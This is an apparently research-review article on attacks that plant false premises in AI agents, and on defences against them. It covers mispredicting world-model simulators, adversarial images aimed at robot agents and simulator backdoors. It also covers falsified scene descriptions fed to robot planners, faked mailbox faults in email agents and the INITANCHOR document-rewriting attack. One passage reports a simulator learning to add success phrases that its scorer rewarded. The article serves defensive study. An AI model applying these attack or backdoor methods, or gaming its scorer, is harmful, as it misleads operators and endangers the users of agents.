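In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber split an agent into a large network that learned how its environment behaves and a small controller that chose the actions. The small controller was much easier to train by trial and error, which works poorly on a large network because, when a reward comes late, it is hard to tell which parameters contributed to it. Dreamer, from 2019, learned its behaviour from futures predicted by a learned model, and MuZero used a learned model to plan its moves in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. Researchers usually call this kind of learned simulator a world model, although it mainly supplies predictions.

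Simulators of text came later. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) introduced Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model trained on records of running software. In its Python data, each action is a line of code and the observation is the value of every local variable after that line runs. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) presented a simulator for seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web browsers and phones, based on more than 10 million recorded interactions. The Qwen Team used it mainly to train agents. Search agents trained in its invented worlds scored 50.3% on a test of real web searches, compared with 45.6% for agents trained with a live search engine.

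Such a simulator could also vet a command before an agent runs it. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) examines what could go wrong.

### A clean-up that deletes the wrong files

In their main example, an agent is about to run a deployment script that first deletes files left over from an earlier build. The script finds the project's folder through a variable called GITHUB_WORKSPACE, which GitHub sets automatically on its test servers. The simulator treats the variable as set and predicts a harmless clean-up, so the agent runs the script. But the variable has no value on the agent's machine, so the path that should lead to a folder inside the project leads to /bin, and the script deletes the basic system programs stored there.

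The agent's false premise was that the command was safe. To cause this, an attacker only has to get the agent to consider a script that the simulator mispredicts, without falsifying any observation. Comparing the prediction with the result would reveal the error, but only after the files were gone.

One command would have shown that the variable was empty, but other errors are harder to prevent. Imgrund and colleagues identify seven causes of misprediction and consider four of them fundamental: running time, chance, missing knowledge and the outside environment.

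**Running time.** One script computes the Ackermann function, which can take an enormous number of steps even for small inputs. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the correct answer, 65,533, within the 30 seconds allowed, perhaps because it had memorised the answer. The real script had not finished after an hour. An attacker could use such a script to tie up a machine. Imgrund and colleagues point to the halting problem, Alan Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever finish. That proof doesn't rule out predicting what happens in the first 30 seconds, since anyone can run the script for that long. But in practice, predicting some programs accurately takes as much computation as running them. The simulator also has no information about how fast or busy the real machine is.

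**Chance.** In another script, three processes race to write the letters X, Y and Z, and the operating system decides the order. When run, the script produced YXZ. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted XYZ, the order in which the processes appear in the script, and it also predicted the order of appearance for similar scripts. An attacker could write a script that does harm only when the letters are written in an order other than the predicted one.

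**Missing knowledge.** Software changes after a simulator's training ends, and the real machine may also run an older version than the one simulated. One script used an option added to a file-size tool in 2026. Both simulators predicted that it would work, but the command failed because the test machine had an older version of the tool. The option reports a file's actual size, which was 5 bytes, but both simulators predicted the 4 kilobytes that the file occupies on disk. This suggests that they had not learned what the option means, although Imgrund and colleagues say they had.

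**The outside environment.** Both simulators predicted that a network connection called eth0 was working. The machine had no such connection, but nothing in the script indicated that it was missing.

Better models may fix the other three causes of error. Simulators lose count in long outputs. When Qwen-AgentWorld was asked to simulate a script that prints "hello" a million times, it wrote the word 18,380 times and never finished its prediction. The operator pays for that text, and pays again if the agent reads it. A simulator can also mistake faulty code for the familiar procedure it resembles, or follow an instruction hidden in a script's comments.

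### The test of 700 scripts

Imgrund and colleagues had a free language model write 100 short scripts for each cause. They ran the scripts on an isolated test machine, with a limit of 30 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory. Both simulators had to predict each script's exit code (a number that shows whether the script succeeded) and its exact printed output. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

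| Cause | Qwen-AgentWorld, exit code | Qwen-AgentWorld, output | Code World Model, exit code | Code World Model, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 72 | 48 | 56 | 31 |
| Chance | 94 | 31 | 92 | 9 |
| Missing knowledge | 95 | 41 | 85 | 9 |
| Outside environment | 87 | 5 | 93 | 11 |
| Long outputs | 87 | 25 | 26 | 16 |
| Misleading code | 100 | 91 | 90 | 31 |
| Injected instructions | 100 | 96 | 99 | 55 |
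| Overall | 91 | 48 | 77 | 23 |

The accuracy scores for exit codes overstate how well the models predict failures, because 612 of the 700 scripts finished normally. A simulator that always predicted success would have scored 87%, which is above Code World Model's score and just below Qwen-AgentWorld's. For the 88 scripts that failed or exceeded the limits, Qwen-AgentWorld got about 41 exit codes right and Code World Model about 2. Both are biased towards predicting success, so they are least reliable on the scripts where a warning would matter most. Even a correctly predicted exit code doesn't show that a script is safe, because a script that empties /bin can still return a success code.

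Training may contribute to this bias. The Qwen Team noticed that its simulator had learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully", because the language model that scored its predictions rewarded them. The team took steps to prevent this. Code World Model was trained differently and had an even stronger bias, so this learned behavior is unlikely to fully explain the bias.

The researchers also ran scripts for up to an hour and had both simulators predict how long each would take. Both underestimated the time in 95% of cases, often by more than 20 minutes. Code World Model predicted less than a second for 90% of the scripts, and Qwen-AgentWorld did so for 19%. In fact, 21% of the scripts did not finish within the hour. These percentages probably describe only the 100 scripts about running time, because only 75 of the full 700 exceeded the original time or memory limit, and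 21% of 700 would be 147.

Injected instructions had little effect on Qwen-AgentWorld, although they cause a lot of trouble for other language-model agents. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict what code does can learn to ignore comments, because comments don't change the result. Code World Model was less resistant. In one case it followed an instruction in a comment and printed "error" when the correct output was 53. But nobody revised the injections after they failed, and revision greatly improved the attacks on PIGuard and on Michelle's assistant.

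### Mispredictions and completed attacks

According to the paper's abstract, attackers can cause mispredictions with a success rate of up to 95%. This matches Qwen-AgentWorld's 5% accuracy on outputs that depend on the outside environment, a measure that counts a wrong guess at the current time as a success for the attacker. The Qwen Team's own, more lenient benchmark accepts any plausible time, which is reasonable for a training simulator because it only has to imitate a realistic machine. A safety check, however, has to predict what will happen on the particular machine where the command will run.

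Imgrund and colleagues measured how often the simulators were wrong, but not how often an agent then did something harmful. They deliberately published no complete attacks and knew of no publicly available agent that relied on such a simulator. They left open how the attacker gets a script to the agent and how the agent decides whether a prediction is acceptable. They also describe a risk that they did not measure. The simulator keeps the whole command history in its context, so an attacker might extract a secret key that the agent has already deleted from the real machine.

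The comparison between the two simulators has limits too. Both received instructions written for Qwen-AgentWorld, which may have put Code World Model at a disadvantage. The researchers also tested only the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model, which has 35 billion parameters, and not the larger one, which has 397 billion. But the larger model scored slightly higher on the Qwen Team's benchmark, with 58.7 out of 100 compared with 56.4.

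An imperfect check could still be better than none if it doesn't make the agent less careful. But an attacker can download the two simulators and try out scripts on them in advance. Even if a simulator were correct on 95% of an attacker's scripts, the attacker would need to try only about 20 on average to find one it got wrong.

### How to limit the damage

Imgrund and colleagues recommend treating both the agent and the simulator as untrusted, and they propose measures at three levels:

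- **The simulator.** Developers can tell it about the real machine, including the operating system, the time and the current load, and let it look up more when needed. A list of the machine's variables would have prevented the mistaken clean-up. They can also train the simulator on misleading code and injected instructions.
- **The agent.** Before asking for a prediction, the agent can remove comments and unused code. It can choose random numbers or look up the date in advance, but the real run must then use the same values. For a race between processes, it can request several predictions and see whether they differ, although language models are poor at imitating chance.
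- **The real machine.** Limits on time and memory stop a script from running indefinitely. They can also interrupt legitimate work and leave the machine in an unexpected state, so they need care.

According to the paper, a virtual machine, which runs the command on a software copy of a computer, is more reliable than a learned simulator but less flexible. When a faithful copy is available, it avoids most of the guesswork, though it can still differ from the real machine in timing, random outcomes and outside connections.

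### Altered images and imagined futures

A robot can't use a virtual machine to find out what will happen when it grips a cup, so robotics depends more heavily on simulators. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four Dreamer-type agents on 20 simulated tasks, such as closing a window with a robot arm or balancing a pole. These agents keep an internal estimate of their situation, predict how it will change, and estimate how much reward will follow. The attacker had full access to each agent and made small changes to its camera images to disrupt a particular part of the agent.

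The most robust agent, R2-Dreamer, scored 0.87 on the robot-arm tasks when the changes were random, but only 0.47 to 0.65 when the attacker calculated them. A score of 1 would mean perfect performance at every strength of attack. On the other tasks, the scores were 0.82 for random changes and 0.35 to 0.42 for calculated ones.

Lowering the agent's estimate of future reward was the most damaging attack in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, and making its choice of action more random was the most damaging in another 28. Attacks on the components that set these agents apart from ordinary learned policies, namely the internal estimate of the situation and its consistency with the agent's own prediction, did the most damage in only 8.

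Attacks in the first half of a run did more damage than attacks in the second half. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that persist in the agent's memory. But a simulated robot that falls over early also has to recover physically, whatever it remembers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. *Adversarial Attacks Against World Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), by mostly the same team, presents an attack that needs access only to the part of the agent that processes images.

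A wrong prediction may matter less if the robot keeps correcting itself from what it sees. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (Chen, Ji and Guo, 2026) compares attacks on two systems that imagine the future before acting. The first kept reacting to feedback from its surroundings, and its success rate fell only from 97.8% to 96.6%. The second imagined the results of four possible actions and chose the best, and its success rate fell from 55% to 5%. Random changes of the same size did it no harm. The result for the second system comes from 20 runs of a single task.

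A follow-up test makes the cause less clear. At a higher attack strength, the researchers showed the altered image only to the part of the second system that ranks the imagined actions, and the robot still succeeded in 60% of runs. When they showed it only to the part that carries out the chosen action, the robot always failed. That part uses both the camera image and an imagined future, so the failure could have come from either input.

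### Simulators that teach the wrong consequences

An attacker can also interfere earlier, while a robot is learning what its actions do. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how the maker of an ordinary physics simulator could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the robot sees a certain trigger. The simulator occasionally shows the trigger during training. If the robot responds with the attacker's chosen action, training continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones, which usually makes the robot do badly. The robot learns to take the chosen action when it sees the trigger, even though the attacker never changes its rewards.

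Robots in three standard simulated tasks took the attacker's chosen action 92% to 99% of the time when they saw the trigger, which had appeared in about 1% of their training steps. When the trigger was absent, they performed about as well as robots trained without the backdoor. The backdoor also worked on physical robots. A wheeled robot accelerated into another robot at a crossing, and a robot waiter turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball it was carrying.

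*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on learned simulators through the data that people feed them. The attacker supplies recordings of safe robot behaviour, with the video altered too slightly to notice. A robot trained directly on the recordings would be safe, but if a developer uses them as starting points in a learned simulator, the simulator's predictions break down unless the robot takes the attacker's chosen action. In a simple navigation task, altering 5% of the starting images was enough to plant a backdoor. The agent solved the task normally but ran into a corner when it saw the trigger.

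The same researchers attacked Cosmos-Predict 2.5, which generates videos of a robot from an image and a written instruction. In one test, the instruction was to put a toy in a gift box, but an altered image made the model show the robot packing a gun instead. With a vague instruction and a slightly unfamiliar camera angle, the model showed this every time. With a specific instruction and a familiar angle, it did so 10% of the time, compared with 5% without an attack. The videos were too flawed to train a robot, with objects sometimes appearing from nowhere, so the researchers could not show that the attack would produce a dangerous robot.

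Other attacks target simulators of streets and interactive scenes. *BadWorld* (2026) describes nearly invisible changes to an image that make the simulated scene become incoherent. The changes are designed to keep working when the user chooses different actions. *When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026) reports that attacks on driving simulators produced the attacker's chosen result 55% of the time. Training on the corrupted videos made a driving system about 20% worse at open-loop planning, in which it plans a route without seeing the results of its own actions.

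## How a false premise survives correction and reaches execution

An agent that accepts a false premise may never act on it, because its next observation may contradict the premise or the plan may fail when the agent tries to carry it out. Attack studies usually report only the final outcome, which doesn't show where the failed attacks stopped. Two studies from August and September 2026 examine the steps in between. The first follows false premises from a robot's plan to its actions, and the second measures how well agents correct themselves when their tools return evidence against a misleading document.

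### False entries in a scene description

A language model that plans for a robot often receives the scene as text, which other software generates from camera images, maps and progress reports. The planner processes this description alongside the user's instruction. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* presents an attack on the description called environment state-text injection (ESTI).

The description covers the objects, their properties and arrangement, what the robot can do with them at this stage of the task, and what happened after its last action. The attacker chooses a goal in advance and may alter only the entries relevant to it. The altered entries must keep their normal format and agree with one another. They can't mention an object that isn't in the scene or an action the robot can't perform, and they can't add a separate instruction. The researchers don't specify how the attacker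 changes the entries, which could happen through misleading camera input or a corrupted map.

The attacker falsifies different entries for different goals. To make the robot take the wrong object, the attacker alters the recorded properties of objects or the relations between them. A false location can send the robot to the wrong place, and a false report about its last action can lead it to "recover" in a way that helps the attacker.

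In one simulated room, the user asks the robot to pick up some bread, and the attacker wants it to pick up a tomato. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker restates the goal as something the simulator can check, namely that the robot is holding the tomato. The researchers have already confirmed that the room contains a tomato and that the robot can pick it up.
2. The attacker alters the entries that the planner uses to work out which object to fetch. An altered entry might, for instance, give the tomato a property that belongs to the bread.
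3. The planner reads the unchanged request and the false description, and writes a coherent plan to fetch the tomato.
4. The executor carries out the plan, and the simulator records that the robot is holding the tomato.

Some of the alterations are harder to classify as false facts. An entry about the stage of the task can contain a rule about what must happen next, which is close to an order even though it is part of the description.

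### Adopting an aim and achieving it

The researchers tested ESTI in three simulated environments. In ProgPrompt, the planner writes a program for household tasks. VoxPoser plans the movements of a robot arm, and AI2-THOR provides indoor rooms with objects to handle. They counted how often the plan was directed at the attacker's goal, and how often the simulator's final state showed that the robot had achieved it. Both rates cover only tasks the robot completed when there was no attack. All figures in the table are percentages.

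| Planning model | Environment | Plans that adopted the aim | Runs that achieved it | Achieved, as a share of adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ProgPrompt | 100.0 | 47.1 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | VoxPoser | 97.4 | 42.1 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AI2-THOR | 100.0 | 48.1 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | ProgPrompt | 98.2 | 63.6 | 65 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | VoxPoser | 91.4 | 41.4 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | AI2-THOR | 47.6 | 34.3 | 72 |
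| Qwen-3.6-Plus | ProgPrompt | 91.1 | 44.4 | 49 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | VoxPoser | 100.0 | 48.4 | 48 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | AI2-THOR | 100.0 | 50.5 | 50 |

Across the three environments, an average of 99.1% of DeepSeek's plans adopted the attacker's aim, but only 45.8% of runs achieved it. When the researchers put ordinary injected commands with the same aims in the same place, 80.5% of plans adopted those aims and 34.6% of runs achieved them.

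ESTI's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from the planning stage. Once a plan included the attacker's aim, the robot achieved it about 46% of the time with false entries and 43% with injected commands. The paper suggests that plans based on injected commands are less likely to be executable, but a three-point difference is weak support for that.

The paper attributes the failures after planning to missing or unreachable objects, actions whose preconditions the robot had not met, and poor plans, but it doesn't report how often each occurred. Some attacks alter only the first description, so a few planners may have corrected themselves after reading later, accurate ones.

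Many of these obstacles would also stop the robot from completing legitimate tasks. With no attack, DeepSeek completed only 25% of the tasks in VoxPoser and 45% in ProgPrompt. *AgentDojo* (2024) noted that weaker models often fail to carry out an attacker's goal even after they accept the planted instruction. The gap may therefore shrink as robots get better at their tasks, although no experiment here tests that. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for web agents, counting how often an agent clicks a planted button or link separately from how often the attacker's aim is achieved.

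GPT-5.6-Luna's plans adopted the aim 79.1% of the time on average. Its lower figure comes mainly from AI2-THOR, and the paper does not explain why the model was more resistant there. Even in that environment, it adopted 47.6% of the aims when they arrived as false entries, compared with only 6.7% when they arrived as injected commands. For Qwen, the figures were 100% and 5.8%, so a planner can resist nearly all injected commands and still accept false entries.

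The false entries worked reliably only when they looked plausible. In a further test, adoption fell from 100% to 12.5% when the researchers stopped matching each false statement to the kind of entry where it belonged, and to 37.5% when they stopped making the altered entries agree with one another. Similarly, someone who falsifies a power grid's meters has to change several readings together so that they agree.

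An attack can change a robot's actions less and still succeed more often. In ProgPrompt with DeepSeek, injected commands changed the sequence of actions more than ESTI did (average difference scores of 4.59 and 3.01), but they achieved the attacker's aim less often because some of the extra actions were irrelevant or impossible. A monitor that flags unusual behaviour could therefore miss the more successful attack.

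The researchers also tried ESTI on a humanoid robot. This robot doesn't send camera images to its planner, so they wrote the scene description by hand in both the normal and the attacked runs. The user told the robot to follow a set route once and return to its starting point. After the researchers altered the description, the robot left the route partway and walked towards a computer. The demonstration shows that false text can change where a real robot walks, but not that an attacker could get the robot's own perception to produce that text. The researchers gave no success rate for the demonstration, and the study tested no defences.

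### When acting takes only a tool call

An agent that sends and deletes email faces fewer physical obstacles. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025, since revised), Wu, Nan and colleagues attacked such agents with emails that made the mailbox appear to have a technical fault. The fault seemed to block the user's request, and the email presented the attacker's action as the remedy. The proposed remedy makes this partly an injected command, but most of the attack's success depended on the false fault. The full attack succeeded in 353 of 480 trials (73.5%). The success rate was 23.1% without the fault, and 40.4% with the fault but without the reasoning that led to the remedy.

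The researchers read the visible reasoning of the models in all 353 successful trials. Every time, the model treated the fault as real and tried to fix it before returning to the user's task. They also sorted the 127 failures by where the attack broke down:

| What stopped the attack | Trials |
|---|---|
| The model did not accept the fault | 27 |
| The model accepted the fault but not the remedy | 21 |
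| The model refused | 16 |
| The agent asked for confirmation or further authorisation | 12 |
| The agent carried out only part of the action, or did it wrongly | 25 |
| The result did not meet the study's definition of success | 14 |
| A tool or permission was missing, or the software failed | 12 |

In the trials in the last three rows, the agent decided to act 404 times, and 353 of those decisions (about 87%) produced the attacker's outcome. For DeepSeek's robots, the figure was 46%. A false premise is more likely to lead to harm when the harmful action takes only one or two tool calls.

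Wu and colleagues also built a guard that compares the claimed fault with the mail provider's own records, then checks whether the proposed action suits the user's task and the fault. None of the 480 attacks succeeded against it. When the models were instructed to distrust unsupported claims about the mailbox, 60.6% of attacks still succeeded, because a model can't determine from an email alone whether a mailbox is full.

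### What each round of feedback corrects

Some agents write a first plan, call a tool, read the result, revise the plan, and repeat. Each round gives them a chance to discover a false premise. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each round helps.

In one task, a bank's agent decides whether to approve a loan to a freelancer with a debt ratio of 55% without further review. The attacker wants a direct approval and controls a document about the applicant. The agent can use one tool to look up the bank's policy, which rules out direct approval above a debt ratio of 50%. A second tool reports that the applicant can't afford another loan. The attacker can't alter either tool.

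The researchers built 112 such tasks in 16 fields, each with tools that held enough evidence to defeat the attacker. They tested four ways of using feedback, all with GPT-5.1. ReAct, the simplest agent, revises its plan from tool results alone. Self-Refine adds the model's own criticism, Reflexion adds a written reflection on everything so far, and CRITIC consults independent sources of knowledge.

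The first round of checking reversed 46% of the conclusions that the attacker had induced. The second reversed 12.8% of those that remained, and the third reversed 7.1% of those still left. Out of 100 induced conclusions, about 54 survive the first round, 47 the second and 44 the third, so an agent that runs three rounds gets most of its protection from the first. The researchers call this initialization anchoring. Two of the three attacks in this part of the study injected commands, and the third used subtler bias, so the figures aren't specific to false facts.

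### Weaker rounds or harder cases

The falling rates don't prove that later rounds are weaker, because earlier rounds may have already reversed the easy cases. For example, suppose that 48% of the induced conclusions were easy to reverse and 52% were hard, and that each round reversed 90% of the remaining easy ones and 6% of the remaining hard ones. The three rounds would then reverse 46%, 14% and 7% of the cases that reached them. These rates almost match the real ones, although every round in the example is equally effective.

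Zang and colleagues therefore intervened in one round at a time. In one test, they cancelled a round by forcing the attacker's conclusion to survive it, then let the later rounds run normally. If all rounds were equally good at catching the conclusion, it wouldn't matter which one they cancelled. In the imaginary example, cancelling any single round raises the attack's final success by only about 3 percentage points. In the experiment, cancelling the first round raised it by 29.9 points, because the later rounds failed to catch most of what the first would have caught. Cancelling the second raised it by 9.0 points, and cancelling the third by 3.8.

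The opposite test replaced the attacker's conclusion with a corrected one. This lowered the attack's success by 13.7 points when done in the first round and had less effect when done later.

However, cancelling a round also leaves a record in the agent's history that it saw the objection and kept its conclusion, which could make the agent less likely to change that conclusion in later rounds. The experiment shows that an early endorsement is hard to undo, but it may understate how effective later rounds are on their own.

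A third test checked whether the misleading material did well in the first round only because the agent was meeting it for the first time. The researchers introduced the same material before planning or after one, two or three rounds, and gave the agent the same number of rounds afterwards. The later the material arrived, the less often it succeeded, with rates falling from 43.5% to 38.7%, 34.4% and 29.9%. Survivor bias can't explain this, because no cases had dropped out before the material arrived.

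When the material arrives late, the agent has also had extra rounds to gather genuine evidence, which might help even an ideal reasoner resist it. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the first plan. The difference is also fairly modest, since material that arrived after three rounds still succeeded almost 30% of the time.

### Why the first conclusion persists

The agent's own history appears to be a large part of why a false premise survives correction. With its full history in context, the agent ended up with the attacker's conclusion in 43.5% of cases. The rate was 30.7% when the agent could see only the task and the previous round, and 27.2% when the researchers kept the whole history but replaced the passages that supported the attacker with neutral text. The 27.2% result suggests that the content of the history matters, not only its length.

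If an agent mistakes its own earlier conclusion for new evidence, that conclusion can raise its confidence just as real evidence would. After one false report of a blocked road, the delivery robot assigned a probability of 0.68 to the blockage. A report of a clear road from an equally reliable, independent source would bring the probability back to 0.1, and the robot would take the main road. But if the robot had counted its own plan for a detour as a second report of the blockage, the probability would have risen to 0.98. The same accurate report would then lower it only to 0.68, and the robot would still take the detour.

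Agents also failed to find the evidence that would have corrected them. They kept the attacker's conclusion in 58.8% of cases when their tools returned nothing against it, in 43.5% when they chose for themselves what to look up, and in 18.3% when the researchers gave them all the relevant evidence. Better searching would therefore help a lot, but it wouldn't correct every case.

The researchers wrote four versions of the first plan to see how it affects correction, and kept the material and the first tool result the same.

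| First plan | Induced conclusions reversed in the first round (%) | Final decisions that followed the attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leans against the attacker | 89.5 | 6.0 |
| Neutral | 69.0 | 17.3 |
| Leans mildly towards the attacker | 44.2 | 45.1 |
| Leans strongly towards the attacker | 52.0 | 37.4 |

The mild plan kept the proper criteria for the decision, while the strong one largely ignored them. The researchers think the strong plan was easier to correct because it clashed more visibly with the task. An attacker may therefore do better by biasing a plan slightly than by taking it over.

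### An attack designed to survive the first round

Zang and colleagues used these findings to build an attack called INITANCHOR. It rewrites a document that the agent will review, using plausible claims and slanted framing without explicit orders. The attacker first practises on 15 invented tasks and scores each rewritten document in three ways:

- **Direction:** how far the agent's first plan moves towards the attacker's conclusion.
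- **Plausibility:** how much of the plan otherwise stays the same.
- **Resilience:** how far a revised plan still leans towards the attacker after the agent reads hypothetical evidence against it.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a document has to do reasonably well on all of them. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63 but give an overall score of only 0.43, well short of the 0.7 that the attack requires. The attacker turns what worked into general rewriting rules and applies them to real documents without contacting the agent again.

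The researchers tested two kinds of attacker on five models and six types of agent, two of which had extra warnings about misleading material. The first kind could query the target up to 50 times while practising and see summaries of its plans, and succeeded 76.1% of the time. The second practised on a separate model, with no access to the target, and succeeded 72.0% of the time. Without an attack, the agents reached the same conclusions in 9.0% of cases. The first round of feedback reversed only 21% and 25% of the conclusions the two kinds of attacker had induced.

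Under attack, the agents deliberated for about 5 rounds on average, up from 3.9 without an attack, and gave wrong answers more often. The attack therefore didn't work by cutting their deliberation short.

CaMeL stops untrusted data from changing the steps of a plan, but it reduced INITANCHOR's success rate only to 53% and 49%. The user has asked the agent to judge the document, so a slanted document can change the agent's judgement without adding a step to the plan.

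These success rates are not comparable with the 45.8% for robots, because Zang and colleagues count a success when the agent's final decision follows the attacker, whether or not anyone acts on it. A recommendation to approve a loan is more like a robot's plan than its finished action. The 99.1% of DeepSeek's plans that adopted the attacker's aim is a closer comparison, but that figure excludes tasks the robot couldn't complete normally, whereas Zang and colleagues count every task. The robot study's outcomes also came from the simulator, while Zang and colleagues used language models to judge the agent's output. Those judgements agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 89% to 96% of outputs, depending on the type of agent.

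It also wouldn't make sense to multiply the two studies' rates to estimate how often a false document leads to a harmful act. The email study suggests that if an agent had permission to pay out the loan, few decisions would fail at the last step.

### Removing the agent's earlier conclusions

If an agent's old conclusions make it harder to correct, one remedy is to remove them from its history. Zang and colleagues tried this by having a second model, GLM-5.1, rewrite the agent's history before each new round. GLM-5.1 kept the completed steps, the tool calls and the evidence they returned, but removed recommendations, explanations and plans for later steps, so the agent had to reach its conclusion again from the evidence. All figures below are percentages, and all the agents ran on GPT-5.1.

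| Agent | Attacker's access to the target | Attack success, full history | Attack success, rewritten history | First-round reversals, full history | First-round reversals, rewritten history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Limited | 78 | 33 | 20 | 49 |
| ReAct | None | 74 | 26 | 24 | 61 |
| Reflexion | Limited | 82 | 35 | 16 | 46 |
| Reflexion | None | 73 | 28 | 24 | 58 |

The defence cut the attack's success by more than half in every case, and it doesn't depend on detecting the misleading document. This fits the earlier result for neutralised histories. The researchers measured only the attack's success and the reversals, so how much the defence impairs ordinary work is unknown. An agent on a long task may need its old plans and reasons, for example to remember why it rejected an option. The researchers call the results preliminary, and the attack was designed before the defence existed.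 An attacker who expected the rewriting could try to write a document that misleads the agent again in every round, since the document stays in the context.

The defence also requires access to evidence that refutes the false premise. In all 112 tasks, the attacker controlled one document, and uncompromised tools provided enough evidence to refute it. If the delivery robot can consult only the traffic service that the attacker controls, it can discard its earlier conclusion before every decision and still reach the same one each time.

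## Detecting a gap between an agent's beliefs and reality

A detector has to find out what the agent believes, then compare that belief with information the attacker doesn't control. The first step is easy with the delivery robot because it stores a single number, 0.68, for the chance that the main road is blocked. A language-model agent usually has no such number, so the detector has to extract its beliefs from a long context.

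### Written records of beliefs

One way to make an agent's beliefs visible is to force it to act from a written list of them. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into two language models. The first keeps a list of short claims about the world, such as where the agent is and what it is carrying, and gives each claim one of seven labels ranging from "confirmed" to "unknown". The second chooses actions from the goal, the list and the latest observation, without seeing the earlier history. Because the second model has little other information, the list is a fairly faithful record of the beliefs the agent acts on.

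In tests on text adventure games, the agent completed 79.3% of games using a small Qwen3 model, compared with 74.0% for a model trained to choose actions directly. With only two labels instead of seven, its success rate fell to 65.3%, so the degrees of certainty were useful.

The labels were not very accurate. Singh and colleagues converted them to probabilities and calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. The agent's score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over 14 steps, so it never beat 0.25, although Singh and colleagues state that it stayed below that level throughout. The scoring method may partly explain the poor result, because it treats "unknown" as a probability of zero and so penalises an agent as heavily for admitting ignorance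 of a true claim as for denying it.

Nobody lies to the player in these games, but if someone did, a false observation could enter the list as easily as a true one, perhaps labeled "confirmed".

In Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine, ordinary software applies the belief update from the first section, and the language model receives only the resulting probabilities. In one test, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and each sound comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. With the engine, GPT-4o found the safe door in 38 of 40 games. It found the door in 32 games without any belief record and in 32 when it described its beliefs in prose, because in both cases it opened a door after the first sound.

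Opening the door after one sound loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100). A second matching sound raises the probability to 0.97, and opening the door then gains 6.7 points on average. In a separate run of 25 games, however, the same system succeeded only 21 times, so the first result probably overstates its performance. On a larger task, a simulated computer network with 64 possible states, the differences between the three agents' scores were small enough to be due to chance.

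The sounds were wrong at random, and the software had the correct error rate. If an attacker made both sounds come from the wrong side, the software would correctly calculate a probability of 0.97 for the wrong door. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of their guarantees hold if the model of the environment, which includes the reliability of each source, is wrong.

A third design also controls how beliefs change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose storing each belief with its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it and the reliability of the source. A language model may only suggest a change. Software then checks the evidence and limits the size of the change:

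limit = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty about the claim, and r measures signs of pressure, such as urgency or appeals to authority. The developer chooses the scale η. If η = 1, Q = 0.5, u = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the limit is 0.2. A message that would have raised the robot's belief that a road is blocked from 0.1 to 0.9 raises it only to 0.3. Four such messages would still raise it to 0.9, so the software also compares the accumulated change with the accumulated evidence.

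This is the only one of the three systems that was tested against attackers, and those attackers followed fixed scripts. In 400 attacks through tools and memory, an unprotected GPT-4o-mini agent chose the attacker's tool 6.5% of the time. The belief records stopped every attack, but so did a plain list of trusted tools.

Li and colleagues measured false alarms more carefully on a different problem, in which 1,013 requests tempt a model to answer deceptively. They set each threshold on one group of harmless requests and counted false alarms on another. The results are only indirect evidence about planted falsehoods, but they show how much the choice of threshold matters. All figures are percentages.

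| False alarms allowed when setting the threshold | Unsafe answers let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| 25 | 1.8 | 18.7 |

At the 1% setting the system let through as many unsafe answers as a model with no defence.

### Beliefs inside the network

A monitor could try to read beliefs from the model's internal activity instead of the written record. Li and colleagues cite studies that found signals of truth in that activity even when the model's answer was false. But a network stores many features in the same numbers, which makes it hard to separate what the model believes from what it intends or is only repeating. Signals of the model's confidence can also shift when its instructions change. Li and colleagues conclude that such signals exist but do not give a monitor a reliable record of the model's beliefs.

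Even a perfect reading of an agent's beliefs would complete only the first task. It could expose an agent whose words differ from its beliefs, which would help with models like those in the first section, whose actions changed more than their statements did. In a premise attack, however, the agent's words and beliefs agree. The robot believes that the road is blocked, so a perfect reading can at most show the monitor which belief to check.

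### Surprise tests

A surprise test applies the control room's residual test to an agent. It raises an alarm if an observation is too far from the prediction. If a learned simulator makes the prediction, its errors can also set off the alarm, so the test works best where the world follows a simple rule.

In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) found such a rule for agents that schedule machine maintenance. A learned model estimates from a jet engine's sensor readings how many more cycles the engine can run. The agent uses the estimate to decide how urgently the engine needs work. By slightly altering the readings, an attacker can make a healthy engine appear worn out or hide the wear on a failing one. Restrictions on tools and untrusted data don't catch this, just as they don't catch a false traffic report.

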